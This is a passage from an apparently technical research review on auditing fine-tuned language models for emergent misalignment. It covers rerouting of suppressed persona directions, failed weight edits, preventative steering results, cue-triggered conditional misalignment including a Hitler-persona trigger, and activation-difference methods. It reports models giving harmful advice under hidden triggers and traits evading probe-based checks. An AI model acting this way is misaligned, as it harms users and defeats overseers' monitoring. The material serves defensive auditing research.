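One half of the test measures how easily the behaviour comes back. The author added the persona direction to the activations in increasing doses and measured how far the model's preference shifted from an aligned continuation of a prompt towards a misaligned one. The edited and unedited models both crossed the threshold at a dose of 0.15 (15% of the typical length of an activation), and the edited model's response was 1.21 times as steep. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a larger dose and its preference should have shifted more slowly. Adding a random direction never shifted the preference to the threshold.

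The other half extracts the carrier again from the edited model. About 97% of the new carrier lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance. The edit covered six matrices, and every other layer could still write along the same directions. The carrier could not have regrown, because no training took place between the edit and the measurement.

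The dose test is limited as evidence of suppression because it adds the persona direction directly to the residual stream, so it mainly measures whether later layers still respond to that direction. A model that had stopped producing the direction altogether would probably respond just as strongly, so it would also fail the test.

Extracting the carrier again avoids that problem, but it shows only that the model can represent a reckless writer when a prompt describes one. The unedited base model can do that too, and it gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Both halves of the audit therefore detect a capacity that later training or an unusual prompt could exploit, not a tendency to misbehave unprompted. No answers were sampled from the edited model.

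Two other weight edits also failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published model organisms. That component made up only 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. All three edits assume that the directions that matter in the activations are also the right ones to delete from the weights, so their failure does not rule out a better-chosen edit.

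### Inside or outside the suppressed directions

The relapse under BLOCK-EM and the failed weight edit require different checks, because the signal ended up in different places. Suppose an auditor recomputes a trait direction $v'$ on the finished model, and the columns of $U$ span the directions that the developer suppressed. The share of the recomputed direction that lies inside the suppressed subspace is

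$$f = \frac{\lVert U^{\top} v' \rVert^2}{\lVert v' \rVert^2}.$$

When $f$ is close to 1, as with the 97% above, projecting activations onto the old directions can still reveal the trait, provided the auditor first removes the intervention and uses prompts that call for the trait. A low projection on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether the model could easily start using those directions again, so a dose test is a sensible addition. If the trait returns at the usual dose, the parts of the model that respond to those directions are intact.

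When $f$ is close to 0, a projection on the old directions is only weakly related to the trait, and more prompts or larger doses along those directions will not help. The auditor has to search without assuming where the trait is, by recomputing directions at several layers or by comparing the whole activation with the base model's. One such search found new latents in the relapsed Llama model. Those latents are separate dictionary entries, but their directions may still overlap with the original ones, so $f$ may not be exactly zero in that model.

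A recomputed direction can also be noise, which would give a low $f$ in a space of several thousand dimensions. Two checks in the persona study addressed this. The new carrier had a clearer structure than random data, and adding it to the untouched model produced misalignment. Without such checks, an auditor could mistake a failed extraction for rerouting.

### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering should put less pressure on a model to reroute, because the added vector supplies part of what the model needs to fit the training data, as in the two-direction example. Kaczér and colleagues compared it with several other defences on the same data. Steering was among the best at preventing broad misalignment, but it often stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour too. The figures below are percentages of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on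 two of their datasets.

| Steering dose | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 52.57 | 9.46 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 48.83 | 3.38 | 8.93 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 41.87 | 1.50 | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 29.67 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

With the medical data, a dose of 1 removed most of the broad misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour. With the legal data, every dose reduced both. The narrow behaviour fell further in a 32-billion-parameter model, where a dose of 5 cut misaligned answers to medical questions from 64.33% to 3.20%. The exception was insecure code, which the smaller model learned to write as readily with steering as without. A plausible reason is that the "evil" vector contributes a lot to bad advice but little to insecure code.

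Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the rates exclude incoherent answers, which sometimes matters a lot. With the code data and a dose of 1, only 0.72% of answers to general questions were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. Without steering, 19% were incoherent, and at a dose of 5, only 3.42% were. An auditor who saw only the misalignment rates would have judged the two doses almost equally good.

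Most developers don't mind if a model loses a harmful skill, so the harmless tasks are a fairer test of steering's drawbacks. Steering did not impede training on arithmetic with redefined operators. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, a dose of 5 raised accuracy from 40.7% to 48.9% across five runs, and nobody has explained why. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did not improve with training at a dose of 1, starting and ending at 66.0%.

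One alternative to steering penalised any change in the residual stream at every fifth layer. It barely affected misalignment, which was 20.21% on the medical data compared with 19.75% for plain fine-tuning. Lightly constraining all activations apparently reduces misalignment less than constraining the right ones, although a much stronger penalty might have worked. Another alternative added 5% ordinary conversations to the training data, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much less well than an aligned model did. It reduced broad misalignment by 94.3% on average, close to the 96.6% for steering, and preserved the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues considered it the best method overall.

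### Side effects on refusals

In their audit of preventative steering, Tang and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and drew unsafe requests from StrongREJECT and XSTest as well as HarmBench.

As the dose of the hallucination vector rose from 0 to 3, HarmBench attack success (the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with) fell by 85 percentage points in the larger model, from 91.2% to 6.3%. It fell by 39 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 68 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three models. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a dose of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96%. Scores for coherence and general knowledge hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those and the trait score would have missed the change.

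Much of the drop in successful attacks may only reverse the fall in refusals that the hallucination data had caused. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so their results do not show whether steering restored the original level of refusals or raised refusals above it.

The improvement was also uneven. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a dose of 2.25, then rose to 22.0%. Both Qwen models came close to zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but the smaller model still complied with about 25% to 30% of the unsafe XSTest requests and the larger with about 37% to 43%.

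With the sycophancy vector, the results depended on the benchmark, so an auditor who used only one could have concluded that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved, worsened or stayed the same. That model started and ended at 48% on HarmBench and improved from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. The smaller Qwen model improved from 20% to 14% on HarmBench and from 17% to 5% on StrongREJECT, but became slightly worse on XSTest.

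Each point comes from a single run, so the smaller sycophancy shifts might be due to chance, although the large, consistent drops with the hallucination vector probably are not. The layers steered in the largest model were extrapolated from the smaller Qwen model, and steering at other layers might have suppressed the traits more.

### Misalignment that needs a trigger

Nearly all the misalignment rates above come from general questions that contain no hint of the training data. *Conditional misalignment* shows that such questions can miss much of a model's misalignment. Its experiments test models that look safe after a common defence, using prompts with added cues from the training data. Several of the defences mix or reframe data, including one related to the method that Kaczér and colleagues preferred.

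| Defence against insecure-code training | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
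| Present the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Say that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue does not ask for bad behaviour and the questions are unrelated to programming, but the models still give harmful advice or endorse extreme views, much as they would without the defence. Mixing in harmless data seems to teach a model when to misbehave as well as how often. The other two results are less alarming, since later training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the harmful behaviour, and the teaching cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o (0.3%).

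Inoculation prompting produced less predictable triggers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI. The highest rate of misaligned answers for these inoculated models was about 31%. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in a model trained on secure code.

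A separate experiment used training data that gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, the rate was close to zero in most training runs. Repeating the instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%, and even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the persona.

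Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. The first was to train GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions using text it had written itself. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training text. The second was to add written reasoning to the training answers, which reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1% in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1.

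These experiments did not include preventative steering, but inoculation prompting is closely related to it. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to supply the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, and preventative steering does the same with a vector. A steered model could likewise learn to misbehave when its activations already lie along the trait direction, so any prompt that pushes them there might act as a trigger. The steered Qwen model that Grant and colleagues trained scored much higher for evil under its training prompt than under the default one. This hints at such an effect, but it could also mean that the model had partly learned the trait and tied it to the training prompt.

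## Recomputing the trait direction on the fine-tuned model

An auditor who suspects that a trait has moved away from the developer's vector can extract a new direction $v'$ from the fine-tuned model and compare it with the base model's $v$. Extraction is as easy on the fine-tuned model as on the base model, and the comparison takes little computing, but the result is easy to misread.

### Running the extraction twice

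The two runs should differ only in the model. The auditor keeps the same trait description, opposed system prompts, questions, judge, score thresholds and layer.

In the usual procedure, each model writes its own answers, and a fine-tuned model may write more briefly or bluntly than its base. The two directions would then differ even if both models represented the trait identically. The alternative is to have both models read the same answers. If the directions differ only when the models write their own, the text is probably the cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) used the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to extract a direction from each of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. The medical model had written all of the answers, so the text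 may have suited it better than the other two.

The auditor can then compare the vectors in three respects. Their cosine measures how far the direction has turned. Their norms measure the gap between the average activation with the trait and without it, although fine-tuning can also rescale all activations, so each norm should be divided by the typical length $\mu$ of an activation in the same model. The third comparison is steering strength, or how much the behaviour changes when the vector is added. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, made steering comparable across models by expressing the dose $c$ as a fraction of $\mu$:

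$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Steering is also the original check that a vector has a causal effect. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, adding the "hallucination" vector made a model invent information. An auditor should steer both models with both vectors. If only $v'$ works on the fine-tuned model, its later layers have stopped responding to the old direction. If both work, the old direction still has an effect when added, whether or not the model uses it without steering.

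A cosine of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what two extractions from the same model would give. To find out, the auditor divides the questions into two halves, extracts a vector from each half and takes the cosine between them. This split-half cosine, $\rho$, is the noise floor. The cosine between models should also come from half-sized samples, with one half of the questions for the base model and the other half for the fine-tuned model. Otherwise the shared questions would make the models look more alike than they are. If the true direction has not changed and the errors in the two halves are independent, the expected cosine between models is

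$$\sqrt{\rho_{\text{base}}\,\rho_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

A cosine well below this value, over many random splits, suggests a real change.

### The four readings

Cosines, norms and steering compare the vectors themselves. To learn whether the model's ordinary behaviour has moved towards the trait, the auditor needs its default responses, meaning its answers to ordinary questions with no instruction to show the trait. Let $m_B$ and $m_F$ be the mean activations of the base and fine-tuned models on their own default responses, and let $\hat v$ and $\hat v'$ be the two vectors scaled to length 1. Projecting both means onto both vectors gives four readings:

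| | Base activations | Fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| Base vector | $\hat v \cdot m_B$ | $\hat v \cdot m_F$ |
| Recomputed vector | $\hat v' \cdot m_B$ | $\hat v' \cdot m_F$ |

The useful comparisons are within rows. The difference across the top row is the shift along the old direction, and the difference across the bottom row is the shift along the new one.

It is tempting to compare each model's reading on its own vector, but that mixes two changes:

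$$\hat v' \cdot m_F - \hat v \cdot m_B = \hat v' \cdot (m_F - m_B) + (\hat v' - \hat v)\cdot m_B$$

The first term on the right is a shift in the model's activations. The second comes entirely from replacing the vector, and it can be large because activations lie far from zero. In the Qwen experiment by Grant and colleagues, the base model's projection onto the "evil" vector was -22.9, and they caution that only differences between models are meaningful.

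As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer ablated $v$ during training and an auditor then extracts the trait direction from both models. The split-half cosines are 0.95 in the base model and 0.92 in the fine-tuned one, so an unchanged direction should give a cosine of about 0.93 between models. The auditor measures 0.56. Dividing this by 0.93 to correct for noise gives an estimated true cosine of 0.60.

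Let $u$ again be a direction perpendicular to $v$. In these coordinates the base vector is $(1, 0)$ and the recomputed vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the mean activation on default responses is $(-20, 5)$ in the base model and $(-20, 10)$ in the fine-tuned one.

| | Base activations | Fine-tuned activations | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vector | -20 | -20 | 0 |
| Recomputed vector | -8 | -4 | +4 |

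The recomputed vector detects the change that the base vector misses. Measuring each model along its own vector would give a rise of 16, but 12 of that comes from changing the vector. The remaining 4 is best judged relative to the norm of $v'$. If the norm is 10, the default responses have moved by 40% of the gap between answers that show the trait and answers that do not. The share $f$ of the recomputed direction that lies inside the directions the developer ablated is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so most of it lies outside them.

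A shift of 4 could still be an ordinary by-product of fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues checked for this by also projecting activations onto the vector for another trait and onto a random direction. A harmless fine-tune of the same base model would be another good control.

Haseeb and Tahir effectively measured the bottom row of this table, using the cosine with each fine-tune's own direction instead of the projection. At layer 23, the mean cosine at the last prompt token was 0.073 to 0.087 higher in the fine-tuned models than in the base, and the cosine rose on all ten test prompts in each model. They extracted the directions from other prompts, so the same noise could not affect both the direction and the measurement. The three fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated questions, even though these shifts look small.

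Grant and colleagues made the top-row measurements on training text instead of default responses. The preventatively steered model's activations projected 7.0 lower than its base's on the "evil" vector, while those of a model trained with inoculation prompting projected 2.2 higher. Despite this gap of 9.2 along the base vector, the judge gave the two models nearly equal scores for evil, 33.3 and 31.6. An auditor therefore cannot infer how strongly a model shows a trait from its projection without taking the training method into account.

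### Representing a trait and being disposed to show it

The extraction prompts contain explicit instructions to show the trait. A model that complies can produce the trait on request, and the resulting vector describes how it represents the trait, but the model may never show the trait unprompted. Zeng and colleagues tested 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, including evil, sycophancy and sarcasm. They classed 16 as "steerable", meaning that the trait scored below 70 out of 100 by default but rose by at least 10 points under steering. The model showed only three of the traits strongly by default.

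A recomputed vector with a large norm and a strong steering effect is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse, because the base model probably has such a vector too. The relevant evidence about disposition is the shift of default responses along $v'$, shown in the bottom row of the table.

A model that often fails to show a trait when the extraction prompts ask for it can still yield a vector that steers strongly. At many points during a model's pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the share of answers that showed a trait when a prompt asked for it. That share generally rose, but vectors from points where it was low could steer as strongly as later ones.

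A prompted trait may also differ from the one that fine-tuning instilled. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with their base models instructed to be evil. On 2,000 user prompts, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the base model's activations and how evil the answer was. The fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts farther from the training data (mean correlation -0.75). The instructed models gave more evil answers overall, averaging 49.9 out of 100 against 27.7, but their answers showed no consistent relation to distance (-0.08), as expected for models that never saw that data. A vector extracted from "evil" prompts may therefore represent evil in general and miss a narrower tendency that the model learned from its data.

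One remedy is to build the direction from the fine-tuned model's unprompted behaviour, using its misaligned answers as positive examples and its aligned answers as negative ones. This suits a model that misbehaves often. If only 0.5% of answers are misaligned, collecting 100 positive examples requires sampling about 20,000 answers, so the remedy is least practical for the models that developers have defended most successfully.

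Even so, projection onto such a direction predicts behaviour imperfectly. Li and colleagues extracted directions from misaligned models' responses, then varied eight questions by paraphrasing them or appending random tokens. Depending on the model and the type of change, the correlation between the projection and the evil score ranged from -0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted by regression to predict evil scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. The test was demanding because the meaning of the questions hardly changed, but it suggests that an auditor should trust a large average shift more than a ranking of individual prompts.

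### Directions from other training data

Recomputing would be unnecessary if every fine-tuned model that acquired a trait used the same direction for it. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that this nearly holds for emergent misalignment. Directions from models trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The researchers interpreted this as convergence on a shared representation.

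Haseeb and Tahir's experiment supports them. A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. For each of 368 heads, Haseeb and Tahir copied the head's output from a fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the base model's activation moved towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the fine-tuned model generated answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

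| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that their directions may encode the content or style of the answers as well as misalignment. All three datasets consist of advice to a user, so they would share a style even if they had nothing else in common.

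The convergence does not extend to data in other formats. In the Olmo results described earlier, the medical direction was close to the financial one (cosine 0.77) but unrelated to the insecure-code one (-0.04), and ablating the insecure-code direction made the medical model more misaligned. The financial and insecure-code directions were not much closer, with a mean cosine of 0.18.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for some of the high cosines. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In ordinary chat format, this gave a direction with a cosine of 0.80 to the one from bad medical advice, but when they rewrote the same preferences as code, the cosine was -0.12. Both chat datasets may have taught the model the same trait, which the code version failed to teach, or the directions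 may partly encode the chat format. The cosines alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Convergence therefore seems to hold among advice datasets but does not hold in general. An auditor should borrow a direction from a published model organism only if the organism's training data closely resemble those of the audited model, and should still confirm that the direction works.

Directions can also carry over from a fine-tune to its base. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, took vectors from a model trained on unsafe medical advice and added them to its base, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The base model then gave unsafe answers, most often when the vector was added at a middle layer. Adding it at early or late layers often had little effect. If $v'$ steers the base model, the direction was available before fine-tuning. A null result at one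 layer is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the vector may work at another layer.

### Directions under other personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that prompting the model to adopt a different persona before extraction materially changes the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness. The differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how well the vectors work as probes and how they affect the model in steering. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) argues that refusal also depends on persona, and that treating it as a single isolated direction misses this dependence.

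A low cosine between the base model's trait vector $v$ and the recomputed vector $v'$ can have a fairly innocent explanation. Fine-tuning often changes a model's default persona, which can change the vector's direction without any rerouting around an intervention. An auditor can estimate the size of this effect by extracting the vector from the base model under several personas. If $v'$ differs from $v$ no more than those vectors differ from one another, a change of persona could account for the difference. Repeating the procedure on the fine-tuned model, under the system prompts it will have in deployment, would show whether one recomputed vector is enough for all of them.

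Some directions do survive a change of persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports training linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would pick. The resulting vector tracks the model's preferences as they shift across prompts and situations. A preference between tasks isn't a character trait, so the two findings are compatible. Auditors have to test whether a particular trait vector survives.

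### Directions across pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. They may have existed earlier, but the model could not yet write text coherent enough to extract them. The steering effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion training tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

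The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the finished instruction-tuned model. So an old vector can still steer a model even when its cosine with a newer vector is low.

However, an old vector can pass a steering test and still be a poor detector. If a model's activations shift by 10 units purely along the final direction, their projection onto a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction shifts by only 3. The same vector can steer well because the steering coefficient can be large and the rest of the vector may also affect the trait. Fine-tuning changes a model far less than pretraining does, so cosines as low as 0.3 should be less common in an audit, but a successful steering test with $v$ doesn't justify skipping the recomputation.

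### When the extraction fails

Extraction sometimes succeeds on the base model but fails on the fine-tuned one. This failure isn't evidence that the trait is gone. For example, an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b was recovered from a fine-tuned relative. Even with that vector applied, the model sometimes went back to refusing partway through its written reasoning, so a model can have both a usable trait direction and a working safeguard.

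Preventative steering may make extraction more likely to fail because it can increase refusals, as steering with the hallucination vector did in experiments by Tang and colleagues. A model that refuses more readily may also refuse to act out the trait during extraction, and the auditor would then lose the positive examples for reasons unrelated to the trait.

The auditor can instead run out of negative examples. Grant and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the one under the "evil" prompt scored at least 50 and the one under a neutral prompt scored below 50. An undefended model that gives malicious answers to nearly everything would fail the second condition on most questions, though the auditor would hardly need a vector to detect the trait in such a model.

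Extraction can also fail unnoticed, because averaging over the answers always produces some vector. When Grant and colleagues added their faulty "evil" vector for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to the model, it produced incoherent text rather than malicious text. They computed a replacement from the model's activations on 759 pairs of answers written by a larger Qwen model, and adding that vector raised the evil score to 42.8. A model can process text that it would refuse to generate, so using another model's answers is a sensible fallback whenever extraction fails. If the auditor does this for either the base or the fine-tuned model, the other's vector should be computed from the same answers.

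The steering test identified the bad vector here, but a useful vector can also fail it. In the same model, adding a "pirate" vector produced no pirate speech (a score of 0.1 out of 100). But adding it at the same strength during training on pirate-style answers cut the resulting pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5, so the vector was clearly related to the trait.

### Different vectors with the same effect

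Suppose the extraction succeeds and $v'$ steers the model well. It is still not necessarily *the* direction of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector under certain conditions. For small doses, the effect of adding $\alpha v$ at one layer is approximately linear,

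$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $o$ is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens, $o_0$ is that list without steering, and the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the scores are to the activation. If some vector $n$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jn = 0$, then

$$J(v + n) = Jv.$$

The vector $v$ plus any multiple of $n$ then steers the model exactly as $v$ does, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

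The algebra is sound, but it requires a direction $n$ that has no effect on any prompt, even though $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. Models also score many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a direction with exactly no effect may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that language models have many directions with almost no effect, which would be enough in practice.

Their experiments support a weaker version of the claim. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the outputs with classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. They also compared each mean-difference vector with one from principal component analysis. The cosines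 between the two ranged from -0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. If both vectors have little effect on the outputs, though, this similarity is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

Adding a perpendicular vector still changed the next-token scores considerably. For formality in Qwen, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved them by 40.9 units, nearly as much as steering itself did (43.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length lie $\sqrt{2}$ lengths apart. The Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are better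 evidence of insensitive directions. The experiments suggest that many different vectors have similar effects on a trait score, but they are much weaker evidence that these vectors have the same effect on the model.

Even the weaker claim matters for the four readings. If $v$ and $v + n$ steer a trait equally well, their unnormalised readings of an activation $h$ still differ:

$$h \cdot (v + n) = h \cdot v + h \cdot n$$

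An auditor cannot tell from a steering test which of the two readings to believe. The mean-difference formula is repeatable, since two auditors with the same data will get the same vector. But that vector may still contain components unrelated to the trait. A low cosine between $v$ and $v'$ is therefore ambiguous, because the vectors may differ mostly in components that hardly affect the behaviour. An auditor can at least repeat the readings with a vector from a second extraction method, and be suspicious of any shift that appears with only one method.

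### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that recomputes persona vectors on a preventatively steered model. Tang and colleagues audited such models using vectors computed on the original models. Grant and colleagues came closest when they projected the trained models' activations onto the base model's vector. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* had other aims. BLOCK-EM's second search was on a finished model, but that model had been trained with a penalty rather than steered, and the search was for dictionary latents rather than a trait vector.

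The experiment would need little compute, since one of Grant and colleagues' training runs takes about 15 minutes on a single H100 GPU and an extraction takes less than an hour. Their steered Qwen model is the obvious one to test, because its low reading on the base vector conflicts with its evil score of 33.3. An experimenter could recompute the vector and take all four readings on the answers that earned this score. A rise along the recomputed vector but not along the base vector would be good evidence of rerouting. If both readings rose, the conflict probably came from Grant and colleagues taking their projections on training text. If neither rose, both vectors would be failing to detect the model's malicious answers, and recomputing the direction would not be enough to audit the model.

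## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Recomputing a trait direction starts from the trait's name, so it helps only an auditor who already suspects the right trait. An auditor with access to the base and fine-tuned models can look for changes nobody suspected by running both on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

### The activation difference

For a text $x$, the activation difference at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$ is

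$$\delta_{\ell,j}(x) = h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,j}(x) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}(x).$$

Both models are given the same text rather than generating their own, so any difference between their activations comes from fine-tuning. Subtracting the activations makes sense because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so the axes of its activations should still mean roughly what they did before. In two unrelated models, the same axis could represent completely different things.

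Calculating the activation difference $\delta$ does not involve a trait, because it compares two models rather than two kinds of response. On shared text, the reading along any trait direction $\hat v$ changes by $\hat v \cdot \delta$. This reduces a vector of several thousand numbers to a single number and discards the other information in $\delta$.

Auditors usually average the difference over many texts. If $\bar\delta$ is that average, the size of the change splits into two terms:

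$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta - \bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term is a constant shift, the same for every text. The second is the part of the change that depends on the text, and a method that uses only $\bar\delta$ misses it. For example, if a model's activations shift by 10 units only when a text mentions fishing, and one text in 1,000 does, the average shift is only 0.01 units.

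### Inside and outside the suppressed directions

When a developer has steered along some directions or ablated them, the auditor can ask how much of the change lies elsewhere. With $U$ again spanning the directions the developer acted on, the difference splits into two parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{UU^{\top}\delta}_{\text{inside}} + \underbrace{(I - UU^{\top})\,\delta}_{\text{outside}}.$$

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $\delta$. Take a difference of $(0.3, 0.4, 1.2)$ and suppose the intervention covered the first two axes. The inside part is $(0.3, 0.4, 0)$, with squared length $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. The outside part is $(0, 0, 1.2)$, with squared length $1.44$. The share outside is

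$$\frac{1.44}{0.25 + 1.44} = \frac{1.44}{1.69} \approx 85\%.$$

That share is high in three dimensions, where a random difference would have a third of its squared length outside on average. In a real model, it would be surprisingly low. If activations have 2,000 dimensions and the developer ablated five directions, a random difference has on average 99.75% of its squared length outside the span of those directions. An auditor should therefore expect a high outside share from any fine-tune, and a high share alone is not evidence of rerouting.

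Comparing the model with the same fine-tune run without the intervention is more informative, and the length of the outside part matters as much as its share. In the earlier two-direction example, ordinary training shifted the model by $(0.8, 0.6)$, where the first coordinate is the trait direction. The outside length was 0.6 and the outside share was 36%. Ablation gave $(0, 1.67)$, nearly tripling the outside length. Steering at a dose of 0.625 gave $(0.4, 0.3)$, which has the same outside share but half the outside length. Steering at 2.5 gave $(-0.8, -0.6)$, which matches ordinary training in both share and length even though the trait moved the opposite way. Squared lengths discard the sign, so the auditor should also keep the signed components.

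The outside part also contains everything else the model learned, such as medical vocabulary or a preferred answer format. Its length doesn't show whether it includes the unwanted trait, so someone has to interpret the vector to find out.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method for comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It is designed for an auditor who knows nothing about the training data.

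The auditor first runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, the auditor records the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averages it over the samples. This gives five vectors, $\bar\delta_0, \dots, \bar\delta_4$.

The second step translates each vector into words, in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to the vector, as if the layers in between did nothing:

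$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The other translation, Patchscope, passes the vector through the model's remaining layers instead of skipping them. The fine-tuned model reads a prompt made of repeated pairs (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) that ends in a question mark. The auditor replaces the question mark's activation at the middle layer with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$. Because the prompt repeats each item, the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. The example words can also appear in the output, so Minder and colleagues used three sets of them and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three. They tried 30 values of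 the scale $\lambda$ and had another language model pick the one that gave the most coherent list of tokens.

The lists can directly reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another model was trained only on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats, and it picked up the same preference, an effect called subliminal learning. Its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best of the five positions, a grading model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant, depending on the kind of fine-tune.

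In the third step, the auditor steers the fine-tuned model by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answers 20 everyday prompts. The auditor searches for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model offered tips on high-growth stocks. Steered answers resembled the training data much more closely than unsteered ones.

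Finally, an investigating agent (GPT-5) receives the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers, and has to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It forms hypotheses and can test them by sending a limited number of prompts to both models. A grading model, which is given the true objective, then scores the agent's description from 1 to 5.

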